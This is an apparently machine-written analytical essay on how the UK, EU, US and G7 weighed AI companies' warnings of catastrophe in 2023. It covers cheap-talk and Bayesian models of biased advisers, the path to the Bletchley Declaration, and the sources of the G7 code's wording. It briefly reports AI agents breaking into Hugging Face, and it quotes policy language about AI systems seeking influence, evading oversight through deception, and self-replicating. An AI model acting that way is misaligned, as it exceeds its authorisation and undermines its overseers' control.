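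In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Of those invited, 37.9 percent attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7 percent reported using reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The effect of the invitation alone was smaller, since most invited mayors did not attend.

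The experiment cannot show that the mayors were weighing evidence. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, might have worked as well. The session had the backing of a trusted association of municipalities and of researchers from Columbia and Harvard, so some mayors may simply have taken a cue from them. The case was also an easy one, because reminder letters are cheap and several randomised trials had already tested them. Nobody can run a randomised trial of an AI catastrophe, so a minister briefed on the risk has much less evidence to weigh and more reason to rely on the briefer's reputation.

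### When to follow a source

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins's *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) examines when people can make good decisions by relying on others. A listener can learn from a speaker who knows more about the subject and wants the same outcome. If their interests differ, the listener can still learn if the speaker would suffer for lying, if someone is likely to check the claim, or if the speaker has to give something up to make the claim. Listeners have to judge all this from appearances, so they go wrong when a speaker merely seems knowledgeable or well-meaning.

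Kingdon's congressmen came close to meeting these conditions by choosing colleagues from the right committee who shared their politics. Governments can do the same. Suppose a country of half a million people signs a non-binding declaration because an ally with a good testing laboratory recommends it. Following the ally is sensible, because building its own laboratory would cost the country a great deal and the signature commits it to very little. It would need better grounds before passing an expensive law. It should also ask how the ally reached its view, since the ally may have relied on a briefing from somebody else.

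### Advice from an interested party

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of an adviser whose interests differ from those of the decision-maker. The adviser knows something the decision-maker does not and can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check what the adviser says.

Suppose the danger from a technology lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The government wants its response to match the danger. A company that knows the true figure wants a response 10 points stronger. If the government believed the company's figures, the company would report a danger of 40 as 50. The government would expect this and subtract 10, so the company would add 20 instead. The government would expect that too, so no exact figure from the company can be credible.

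A vague statement from a biased adviser can be credible even when a precise one is not. Suppose a company wants the government's response to be 10 points stronger than the danger warrants, on a scale of 0 to 100, and says only whether the danger is below or above 30. The government responds with the average of the range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If the danger is exactly 30, the company wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which it says. It prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when the danger is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted a response 25 or more points too strong, the government should ignore even its vague statements. A government can therefore learn something from an adviser with a moderate bias, but it should give little weight to that adviser's precise probability of catastrophe.

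A government also has to decide how much a warning should change its own estimate of the risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 technologies pose a serious risk, so the government initially puts the chance for any one of them at 10 percent. A disinterested expert warns about 90 percent of the dangerous technologies and 10 percent of the safe ones, which makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. A warning from this expert should therefore raise the government's estimate to 50 percent.

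Now suppose the warning comes from a company that gains from giving one. The company also warns about 90 percent of the dangerous technologies, but it warns about 60 percent of the safe ones too. That still produces 90 correct warnings, but now with 540 false alarms, so a warning should raise the government's estimate of the probability that a technology is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 14 percent. A government that mistook the company for a disinterested expert would put the probability at more than three times that figure.

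The calculation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is if the risk is real than if it is not. The ratio is 9 for the expert and 1.5 for the company. If a company would lose by warning, for example because regulators would delay its products, it might stay silent about half of the dangerous technologies but would almost never raise a false alarm.

| Adviser | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
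|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Company that gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Company that loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |

A government may not know whether a company gains or loses by warning. If it thinks the two equally likely, a warning should raise its belief to about 20 percent. That is much closer to the 14 percent for a company that gains than to the 74 percent for one that loses, because companies that gain from warnings give more of them, so a company that warns is probably one that gains.

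### Are AI companies' warnings self-serving?

Leaders cited executives' warnings in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in 2026, but such warnings were already prominent before Bletchley. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Critics see several ways a company might profit from this. A product that could end civilisation sounds powerful, which may impress investors and recruits. Talk of future disasters can draw attention away from current complaints about copyright, privacy or bias. Strict rules can keep out competitors who can't afford to comply, and licensing has often suited established companies. In the same month as the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to American senators that an agency should license the most powerful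 models.

On the other hand, few industries tell the public that their products might kill everyone. Such a warning invites regulation and lawsuits, and may frighten customers. AI companies also had private knowledge, since in 2023 they could study models that no government had seen. Some people who gave warnings had little to gain commercially. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers.

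In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This suggests that he did not invent the fear to sell the company's products, but he also formed his view without the private knowledge he later gained as its head. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely than others to found AI companies, so we would expect founders to hold such beliefs even if nothing in their laboratories supported them. Their warnings can therefore be weak evidence even when they are sincere.

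Researchers could learn more by comparing what companies say with what they lobby for. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, reports that 15 of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed named agenda-setting as a way for the industry to influence policy. The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are opinions rather than measurements of influence, but they suggest that a company can talk about catastrophe in public while resisting rules in private.

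SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a more direct test of whether AI companies' warnings were sincere. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Because the bill largely spared small developers, a company that wanted regulation mainly to keep out small rivals had little reason to support it, while one that feared catastrophe had a reason to do so despite the cost. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should make such rules. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition counts somewhat against the view that its warnings were sincere and went against its own interests, although a company can believe in a danger and still prefer national rules. Anthropic's position is modest evidence that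 its own warnings were sincere.

Internal documents would be stronger evidence than public positions. If a company's staff privately gave the same estimates as its executives gave to ministers, publicity would be a less likely motive. It would also help to know whether the company delayed profitable products because of its own warnings, or reported embarrassing failures that nobody else would have found. OpenAI's 2026 disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face was embarrassing, but it is weaker evidence of candour if the truth was likely to come out anyway.

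The most useful figure would be the rate of false alarms, which the example above assumed to be 60 percent. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This looks like a false alarm, but even careful developers will raise some, and one case can't establish a rate. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of each company's specific predictions, including the cases in which it judged a model safe, and independent tests of the same models. A government that can run those tests itself has much less need to guess at the company's motives.

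## Who changed the British government's mind in 2023?

The British government had almost no ability to test AI models itself when its public position on extreme risk changed in the spring of 2023. On 29 March, officials mentioned existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as an unlikely danger that a central team should monitor. On 7 June, the government announced the first global summit on AI safety. The change mattered beyond Britain because British officials gave the demonstrations at that summit in November, where delegations endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

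### From white paper to summit

The March plans appeared in a white paper, or formal policy proposal, which the UK government (2023) opened to consultation until 21 June. Existing regulators would apply common principles, and the central team would watch for risks that fell between them. The white paper listed among these "high impact but low probability" risks such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Politico later reported that the paper gave existential risk four words, though the quoted phrase alone has seven. The plans did provide for monitoring the risk, but they included no argument or estimate.

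Ministers had already said in the National AI Strategy of September 2021 that they took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose goals do not match ours. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge found the white paper's sentence encouraging and looked forward to advising the government.

Officials were less sure about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They wrote that researchers had not agreed on how these models work, what they can do or what risks they pose. Their main response was a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was to build British capability in the technology and secure its benefits. In April the government committed an initial £100 million to it.

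OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Both events probably came too late to affect the government's long white paper, published that month.

On 13 April the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies (Hogarth, 2023). He warned that God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, 2023). He wanted companies to cooperate, spend more on research into controlling AI, and accept some government oversight.

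Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. In a joint statement, they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and called Britain well placed to lead international discussion of safeguards (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023).

The official account does not reveal who raised the subject. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak did. They said that after a polite conversation about the economy, he surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

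The dates conflict, because the declaration that fits this description came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an early copy, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it, or the two sources, speaking long afterwards, may have merged separate conversations. Their account is some evidence that Sunak was already worried, but they may have wanted the prime minister or his visitors to look good.

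The government announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was in Washington to meet President Biden. The table shows how official descriptions changed over the year.

| Date in 2023 | How the government described the Taskforce | How it described extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | A way to build British capability in foundation models and secure their benefits | "high impact but low probability" |
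| 24 May | It would "advance approaches to AI safety" | "existential threats", as a topic discussed with company heads |
| 7 June | It would "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI" | Experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity |
| 18 June | It would lead "vital AI safety research" | "the risks surrounding AI" |
| 7 September | It would "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" | "potentially significant frontier risks" |
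| 26 October | "more funding for AI safety than any other country" | Loss of control "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" |

In 2023, the British government came to think that an AI disaster deserved more attention, but its stated view of the probability hardly changed. Officials called existential risk improbable in March, and Sunak called loss of control most unlikely in October. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, later told a parliamentary committee that her part of government had spent much of the summer on the summit, though she denied that it had ignored other matters.

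The government also changed how it described the £100 million it had committed in April. The Taskforce's job then included building British capability, but by October Sunak was presenting the money as funding for AI safety. The first announcement did mention safety, so this was a shift of emphasis within an existing budget, and it is weak evidence that the government had become more willing to pay for protection against catastrophe.

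### The sentence Sunak quoted

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the declaration on 30 May. Its one sentence stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the three chief executives who had just visited Downing Street, but no leader of Meta signed.

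In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. An expert or minister who has kept quiet for fear of ridicule can speak more freely once Hinton has signed.

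The sentence contained no evidence, probability or date. Readers could learn from it only that these people were worried, so it worked as a cue. An official who wanted to know why they were worried, or how much, would have had to ask them.

A week later, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) introduced the summit by noting that "dozens of leading experts" had warned about the danger to humanity. It cited no test or study of a model. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) later described policymakers as having been "in a state of panic" when the summit was announced.

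Sunak made the borrowing explicit on 26 October, six days before the summit, in a speech at the Royal Society in London. He told the audience that he was quoting a statement by hundreds of leading AI experts, then read out the sentence word for word (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued that when so many of the biggest developers "themselves warn of these risks", leaders have a responsibility to act.

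This argument rests on who is giving the warning, and Sunak added reasons to treat it carefully. He said that some experts thought such a disaster would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. He also pointed out that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, so by his own account outsiders had little means of checking what the developers told them. He proposed an AI Safety Institute to fix this, and the government published its own analysis of the risks the same day.

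Quoting a text doesn't show that it changed the speaker's mind, and the government had discussed existential threats with the chief executives before the warning was published. The press release of 7 June is better evidence of influence, because officials cited the warning only eight days after it appeared, when they announced the summit. But they could hardly have conceived an international summit in eight days. The warning more likely affected the summit's theme or timing, or made an existing plan easier to defend.

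### The Taskforce and its advisers

The government named Hogarth chair of the Taskforce on 18 June, nine weeks after his essay. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. To deal with conflicts of interest, he agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

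In September Hogarth renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Taskforce claimed that its researchers had 50 years of experience between them, and its next report, at the end of October, put the figure at 150 years.

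That expertise came from a fairly narrow range of organisations. Recruits had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control. One partner was ARC Evals, which assessed catastrophic risks and had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. By September the Center for AI Safety, which had gathered the signatures in May, was also a partner, helping the Taskforce consult the wider scientific community.

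The first advisory board was more varied. Three of its seven members worked on national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others included a family doctor and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was helping to organise the summit. But the only two AI researchers were Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Paul Christiano, who had led an OpenAI team working on making models follow human intentions. No prominent sceptic of extreme risk had a seat, although computer scientists were publicly divided over that risk.

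People who believe a risk is real are more likely to want a job studying it, so recruitment would have produced a team weighted towards that view even if ministers had been neutral. A sceptic who thinks AI will never escape control has little reason to leave a well-paid job to test whether it could. The Taskforce also covered subjects, such as cyberattacks and social harms, on which its partners had different interests.

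Hogarth took up his post after the summit was announced, and most of the staff and partners came later still. They could have shaped what delegates saw at Bletchley, but they couldn't have caused the decisions of early June, except through advice given before they held any office. Downing Street may have already decided to take extreme risk seriously and then hired people who agreed.

### The charge of capture

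The best-known case that outsiders had steered the government is Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. Clarke described a network connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and effort and has made AI risk one of its main causes. People from the network had advised the government or worked in it on temporary secondment. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded several of their organisations. Clarke also reported that researchers had presented a paper on regulating frontier AI to No. 10.

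The paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, appeared in July. One of its writers was Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*. Others worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of the paper's writers, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, had joined the Taskforce by the end of October. This supports Clarke's description of a small circle in which the same people wrote proposals, advised officials and then did the work. But the government referred to "frontier systems" on 7 June, a month before the paper came out, so the published paper didn't introduce the term.

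The government disputed that the groups involved had such influence over its policy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that the foundation was serving the interests of AI companies. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, replied that the lobbying was the same as before but the world had changed.

Open Philanthropy faced a similar dispute in the United States two years later, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, attacked its funding of groups that warn about AI. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. This is a reasonable defence of its motives, but it can't settle who influenced Britain, because the dispute is about how those leaders came to share the view.

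Critics had some reason to ask about money. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy also paid for research by people who wanted to restrain those companies. A shared funder can narrow the advice a government receives without asking anyone to change their opinion. If it supports ten researchers who worry about extinction and none who doubt it, officials looking for a full-time specialist will probably find one of the ten.

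*Regulatory capture* means that a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. If AI companies had captured British policy to keep out competitors, we would expect a licensing system that small companies struggled to comply with. The government introduced none, and Sunak said in October that Britain would not "rush to regulate". But light regulation could have suited large companies too. The experts whom Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed about capture worried mainly that it would lead to weak regulation or none.

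The companies did have power over the Taskforce's testing. Sunak announced in June that the three laboratories had promised "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had agreed what that meant. According to TIME, officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The companies refused, because a leak would expose their most valuable property and other governments would ask for the same. Officials dropped the request, and some privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They believed keeping the companies friendly mattered more than a confrontation that might end their access.

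In these talks the government also got the companies to agree not to keep logs of its tests, because it feared they could watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The talks show that the government depended on the companies it wanted to examine. But they took place after the government had changed its position, so they are little evidence of where its concern came from.

Some people moved between government and AI companies. In October 2025 Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic and said he would give the money to the Richmond Project, the charity he had founded with his wife. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs barred him from lobbying the government for either company. Anthropic's chief executive had attended the May 2023 meeting, and a Microsoft executive had praised the summit in the official announcement. Leung had moved from OpenAI to the Taskforce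 and became chief technology officer of the institute that replaced it.

The advisory work Sunak accepted in 2025 can't show what he believed in 2023, because he would have been useful to an AI company whether he had been sincerely worried, had wanted investment, or both. Clifford stayed in public service under the next government. The plan he wrote for it in January 2025 aimed to expand the use of AI but still recommended support for the safety institute. He evidently didn't think that concern about extreme risk ruled out enthusiasm for the technology.

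### Persuasion, learning or ambition?

The argument that a few sources persuaded the government rests on what it cited. It pointed to expert warnings when it announced the summit, and Sunak repeated one in October. The sources also overlapped. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed existential threats with Sunak on 24 May, signed the extinction statement published on 30 May, and gave supportive quotes for the summit announcement on 7 June. An official could easily have counted these as three signs of agreement, although they came from the same two people. Hinton and Bengio were more independent, since neither was working for an AI company by then.

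Belfield's reply suggests that the government learned from events. The reply is persuasive because campaigners had already been making their case for years. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* (2024) lists a report in June 2021, proposals for AI policy in September 2022, and evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that November. If the advice was much the same before and after March 2023, it can't by itself explain why the government changed course when it did.

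The obvious change was GPT-4, which was far better than its predecessor at examinations and at writing software, so a sensible minister would have expected further rapid progress. The evidence on loss of control was more reassuring, because ARC Evals had tested early versions before release and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. Someone who learned only from the tests could have become more worried about future models while concluding that GPT-4 was not dangerous in this way. That is close to what Sunak said in October, but less close to the June announcement, in which officials cited other people's worries and no test results.

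Officials had one frontier researcher, so they could not have learned much on their own by June, though they could read what others had published. In its response to the consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience named "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" as one of the major developments since March. Such concern can grow because experts have discovered something, or because each expert sees that others have spoken. The extinction statement was meant to encourage the second process.

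Lobbying had also changed more than Belfield implies in his reply. The pause letter, Hogarth's essay and the extinction statement all appeared between late March and the end of May, and company heads had started making the argument in person. In the first week of June, Clifford told TalkTV that within two years AI could be capable of threats that "could kill many humans", though he later complained that headlines had left out the nuance. GPT-4 probably made these warnings more persuasive and may have prompted some of them. Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts this pattern when a problem is new.

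Other governments responded differently to GPT-4. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models as part of a broad AI law, and in July the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies. Neither organised an international summit about extreme risk. GPT-4 can therefore help to explain when Britain acted, but something particular to Britain must explain why it chose such a summit.

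The government may have changed its mind partly because it wanted Britain to lead on AI. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported on 12 June that Sunak was positioning Britain to host a possible global regulator. In announcing the summit, officials also mentioned Britain's freedom to act quickly outside the EU, an AI industry that employed 50,000 people, and new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic. In October Sunak said that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. These appeals are all consistent with competition between governments.

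Outside observers read the summit similarly. On the day Sunak joined it, the New Statesman described a strategy of light regulation to attract AI companies' European headquarters, alongside a bid to lead the world on rules. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government thought the bid deserved credit, but his *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* also recorded criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus.

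Belfield's reasoning applies to ambition as well as lobbying. In March, officials had written in the white paper that foundation models gave Britain a chance to "lead the global conversation and set global norms". The wish to lead came before the change, so it can't explain the change alone. Leading also didn't require a summit about catastrophe, since France and India later hosted large AI summits mainly about other subjects. But safety suited Britain unusually well. It had Google DeepMind and university groups that had studied extreme risk for years, and leading on safety didn't require matching American spending on computers.

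These explanations are more convincing together than separately. GPT-4 and the reaction to it made extreme risk a respectable subject, a small and overlapping group told ministers what the danger was, and the government's existing wish to lead made a summit attractive. There is fairly good evidence that the group's warnings mattered, because officials cited them at the time, but almost none that the government had independently confirmed them before 7 June. Nobody outside Downing Street can say with confidence how much Sunak's own judgement contributed, and the only detailed account of him raising the risks unprompted gives a date that doesn't fit the timeline.

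## Where did the wording of Bletchley and the G7 come from?

By mid-October 2023 the British government had put its concern about extreme risk into a draft for other governments to sign. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, described a draft communique (a joint statement) dated 16 October. Britain had sent it to the countries attending the summit and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) also printed extracts, but from the same copy, which Bloomberg had seen, so everything known publicly about the draft rests on one leak.

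### From the draft to the signed text

| Subject | British draft, 16 October | Signed declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| Rank of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
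| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers with special duties | Those with "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | Those whose systems are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
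| General principle | "AI must be designed" | "AI should be designed" |

Twenty of the 22 words in the sentence on catastrophe stayed the same, and one of the two replacements, "serious" harm for "significant" harm, made it slightly stronger.

The negotiators changed the sentences around it more. The word "dangerous" appears four times in Bloomberg's extracts, always describing capabilities, but never in the declaration.

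The clause on control changed most. The draft stated that AI systems might themselves seek influence, which implies that a system could have aims and pursue them against people. The signed version refers only to a mismatch between what a system does and what people intended, which the field calls a failure of *alignment*. A minister who rejected the idea that software could have aims could still accept the new clause. Negotiators also dropped the claim that misuse and loss of control were the most significant frontier risks.

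No government has published the comments that delegations sent to London, so we can't match these changes to countries. British officials may have made some of them unprompted. But whoever edited the draft objected to its account of how a catastrophe might happen, and kept the word "catastrophic".

A summit's host has an advantage in such negotiations because the other delegations start from its text. A delegation that dislikes a phrase has to notice it, propose an alternative and persuade the others, and here delegations had nine days to do so. Phrases that nobody challenges stay as the host wrote them.

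Suppose any one of the 28 other delegations could have had "catastrophic" removed, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of insisting on it. The word would then have survived only about 5 percent of the time. Its survival is therefore good evidence that few governments minded it much. It is much weaker evidence that they believed the warning, because a government that thought catastrophe very unlikely had no reason to insist on removing the word.

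The timetable also left governments little time to study the evidence before agreeing on the wording. In the chair's summary of the summit, the UK government dated its discussion paper on frontier risks to 25 October, the day officials hoped to finish the wording. Delegations may have seen earlier versions, but if not, they were negotiating a statement about the risks before reading the UK's case for it.

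### What other governments wanted

Much of the declaration is not about catastrophe, and these passages are a better guide to what the other signatories cared about. Bloomberg quoted only parts of the draft, so some of these passages may already have been in it on 16 October. If so, they would still show what Britain expected other governments to ask for.

In the UK government's published text, the signatories promised five times to work with or through "existing" international forums. Governments with an established place in the United Nations, the OECD or the G7 had reason to stop a new British summit from rivalling those bodies. The signatories also noted twice that approaches might differ with "national circumstances", which protected every state from having another's rules imposed on it.

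Some of the Bletchley Declaration's wording has recognisable sources in British and EU policy. The signatories recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and the British white paper of March 2023 was titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The declaration's next sentence allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk", much like the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and regulates each class differently. These sentences don't commit the signatories to either approach.

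The passages on development probably mattered most to poorer signatories. In them, governments welcomed policies that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity and linked AI to food security and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed. For a government with no frontier laboratory, these passages had more immediate practical use than the sentence on catastrophe, and signing the declaration meant endorsing both.

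**The European Union** had accepted the strongest version of the concern before Britain drafted anything. In her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement that Sunak would quote six weeks later. Both leaders presented it as a warning from hundreds of experts and company heads. She also proposed a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

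This makes it unlikely that the EU took its position from the British draft, but the two positions weren't independent, since von der Leyen and Sunak cited the same sentence from the same San Francisco non-profit. Their proposals were also similar. Documents sent out with the draft included a plan for an annual "state of the science" report by experts nominated by the attending countries, and Brookings describes the interim version of that report as following the IPCC's approach. Britain may have borrowed the idea from von der Leyen, but the IPCC is such an obvious precedent that both could have thought of it separately.

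In the negotiations, the Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's own legislation. Milligan and Deutsch reported that this included attention to misuse in cyberattacks and to advanced systems escaping control, and that the Commission was pushing for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. Britain had published almost the same phrase in early September as one of its five objectives for the summit, so the Commission was either supporting the host's position or repeating it.

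**The United States** wanted a broader list of dangers. On 1 November, while delegates met at Bletchley, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI policy in London. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) had reported the week before that British officials did not think the speech would overshadow the summit. Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. But she argued that harms already happening also feel existential to the people who suffer them, such as an elderly patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and that governments should deal with the whole range.

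The declaration accommodates her view. Before discussing frontier AI, the signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, and called all these issues "critically important". We don't know whether American officials asked for that paragraph, and many other governments would have wanted it.

Doubt about the danger was probably not why Washington asked for the softer clause on control. Two days before the declaration, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to report on certain powerful models. It defined these partly by their potential for "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". That wording is closer to the British draft than to the text the United States signed.

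On 18 October, two days after the date of the British draft, Xi Jinping announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. It emphasised the equal right of all countries to develop AI and opposed drawing ideological lines. At Bletchley the Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI. The initiative also included a demand that AI always remain under human control, so the Chinese government had endorsed that idea before it signed the declaration, but it had not used the word "catastrophic". The declaration's references to inclusion and developing countries suited Beijing, but also half the other signatories.

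The most influential governments at Bletchley had thus all said in their own texts or speeches that loss of control posed some danger, so the British draft influenced their wording more than their beliefs. There is no comparable statement from most of the other signatories before the summit. They may already have agreed, or they may simply have accepted the host's text.

### How the G7 ranked the risks

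The G7 started with less dramatic concerns. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. The OECD's *Generative AI Issues* lists the subjects they chose: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and the responsible use of the technology. An OECD (2023) summary of an expert meeting held that month named manipulated content as one of the biggest risks of generative AI, which produces text and images.

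The G7 then asked the OECD to find out what G7 members thought. The OECD sent them a questionnaire and published the results on 7 September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which it described as a snapshot of the first half of the year. A witness who cited the survey to Canadian members of parliament said its top risks were, in order, disinformation, copyright, privacy, and bias and discrimination (openparliament.ca). The G7 digital ministers (2023) endorsed the report the same day and listed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and "security and safety" among the main concerns.

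Neither account lists weapons, loss of control or catastrophe among the leading risks. "Security and safety" might cover them, but it might equally mean data breaches and faulty products. The ministers' list ends with "amongst others", so a few members may have raised extreme risks that did not rank near the top. The order would also depend on how the questions were asked, and a survey about chatbots and image generators is likely to draw answers about fake images.

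The idea was available at the time. The OECD's *Risks and Unknowns* names "power-seeking" systems and "collective disempowerment" as longer-term concerns, and a later OECD report, summarised by DataGuidance, included harm from misaligned AI among future risks. So the survey is fairly good evidence that in mid-2023, after GPT-4 and around the time of the extinction statement, the G7 governments as a group were more worried about other things.

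At the same September meeting, the ministers published ten draft principles for companies that develop advanced AI. The first was to take "appropriate safety measures and consider societal risks" before releasing a system. None of the ten mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication, but all three were in the code of conduct that the leaders welcomed less than eight weeks later.

### The American list

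The new items had come from Washington. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments it had negotiated with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment in the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to *red-team* new models, which means having people deliberately attack or misuse them to find their weaknesses. It includes a list of dangers to look for, and the G7 code has a very similar list.

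| Danger | Company commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "lower barriers to entry" (with non-state actors singled out) "for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Cyberattack | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
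| Use of tools | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
| Spreading disruption | None | "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" |

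Two committees would not have arrived at this wording separately. The items on cyberattack share 27 consecutive words, including a reminder that such capabilities may be useful for defence. The weapons items list the same four nouns in the same order, though the G7 version drops the comma between "design" and "acquisition". Scholars use slips like this to work out which medieval manuscript was copied from which.

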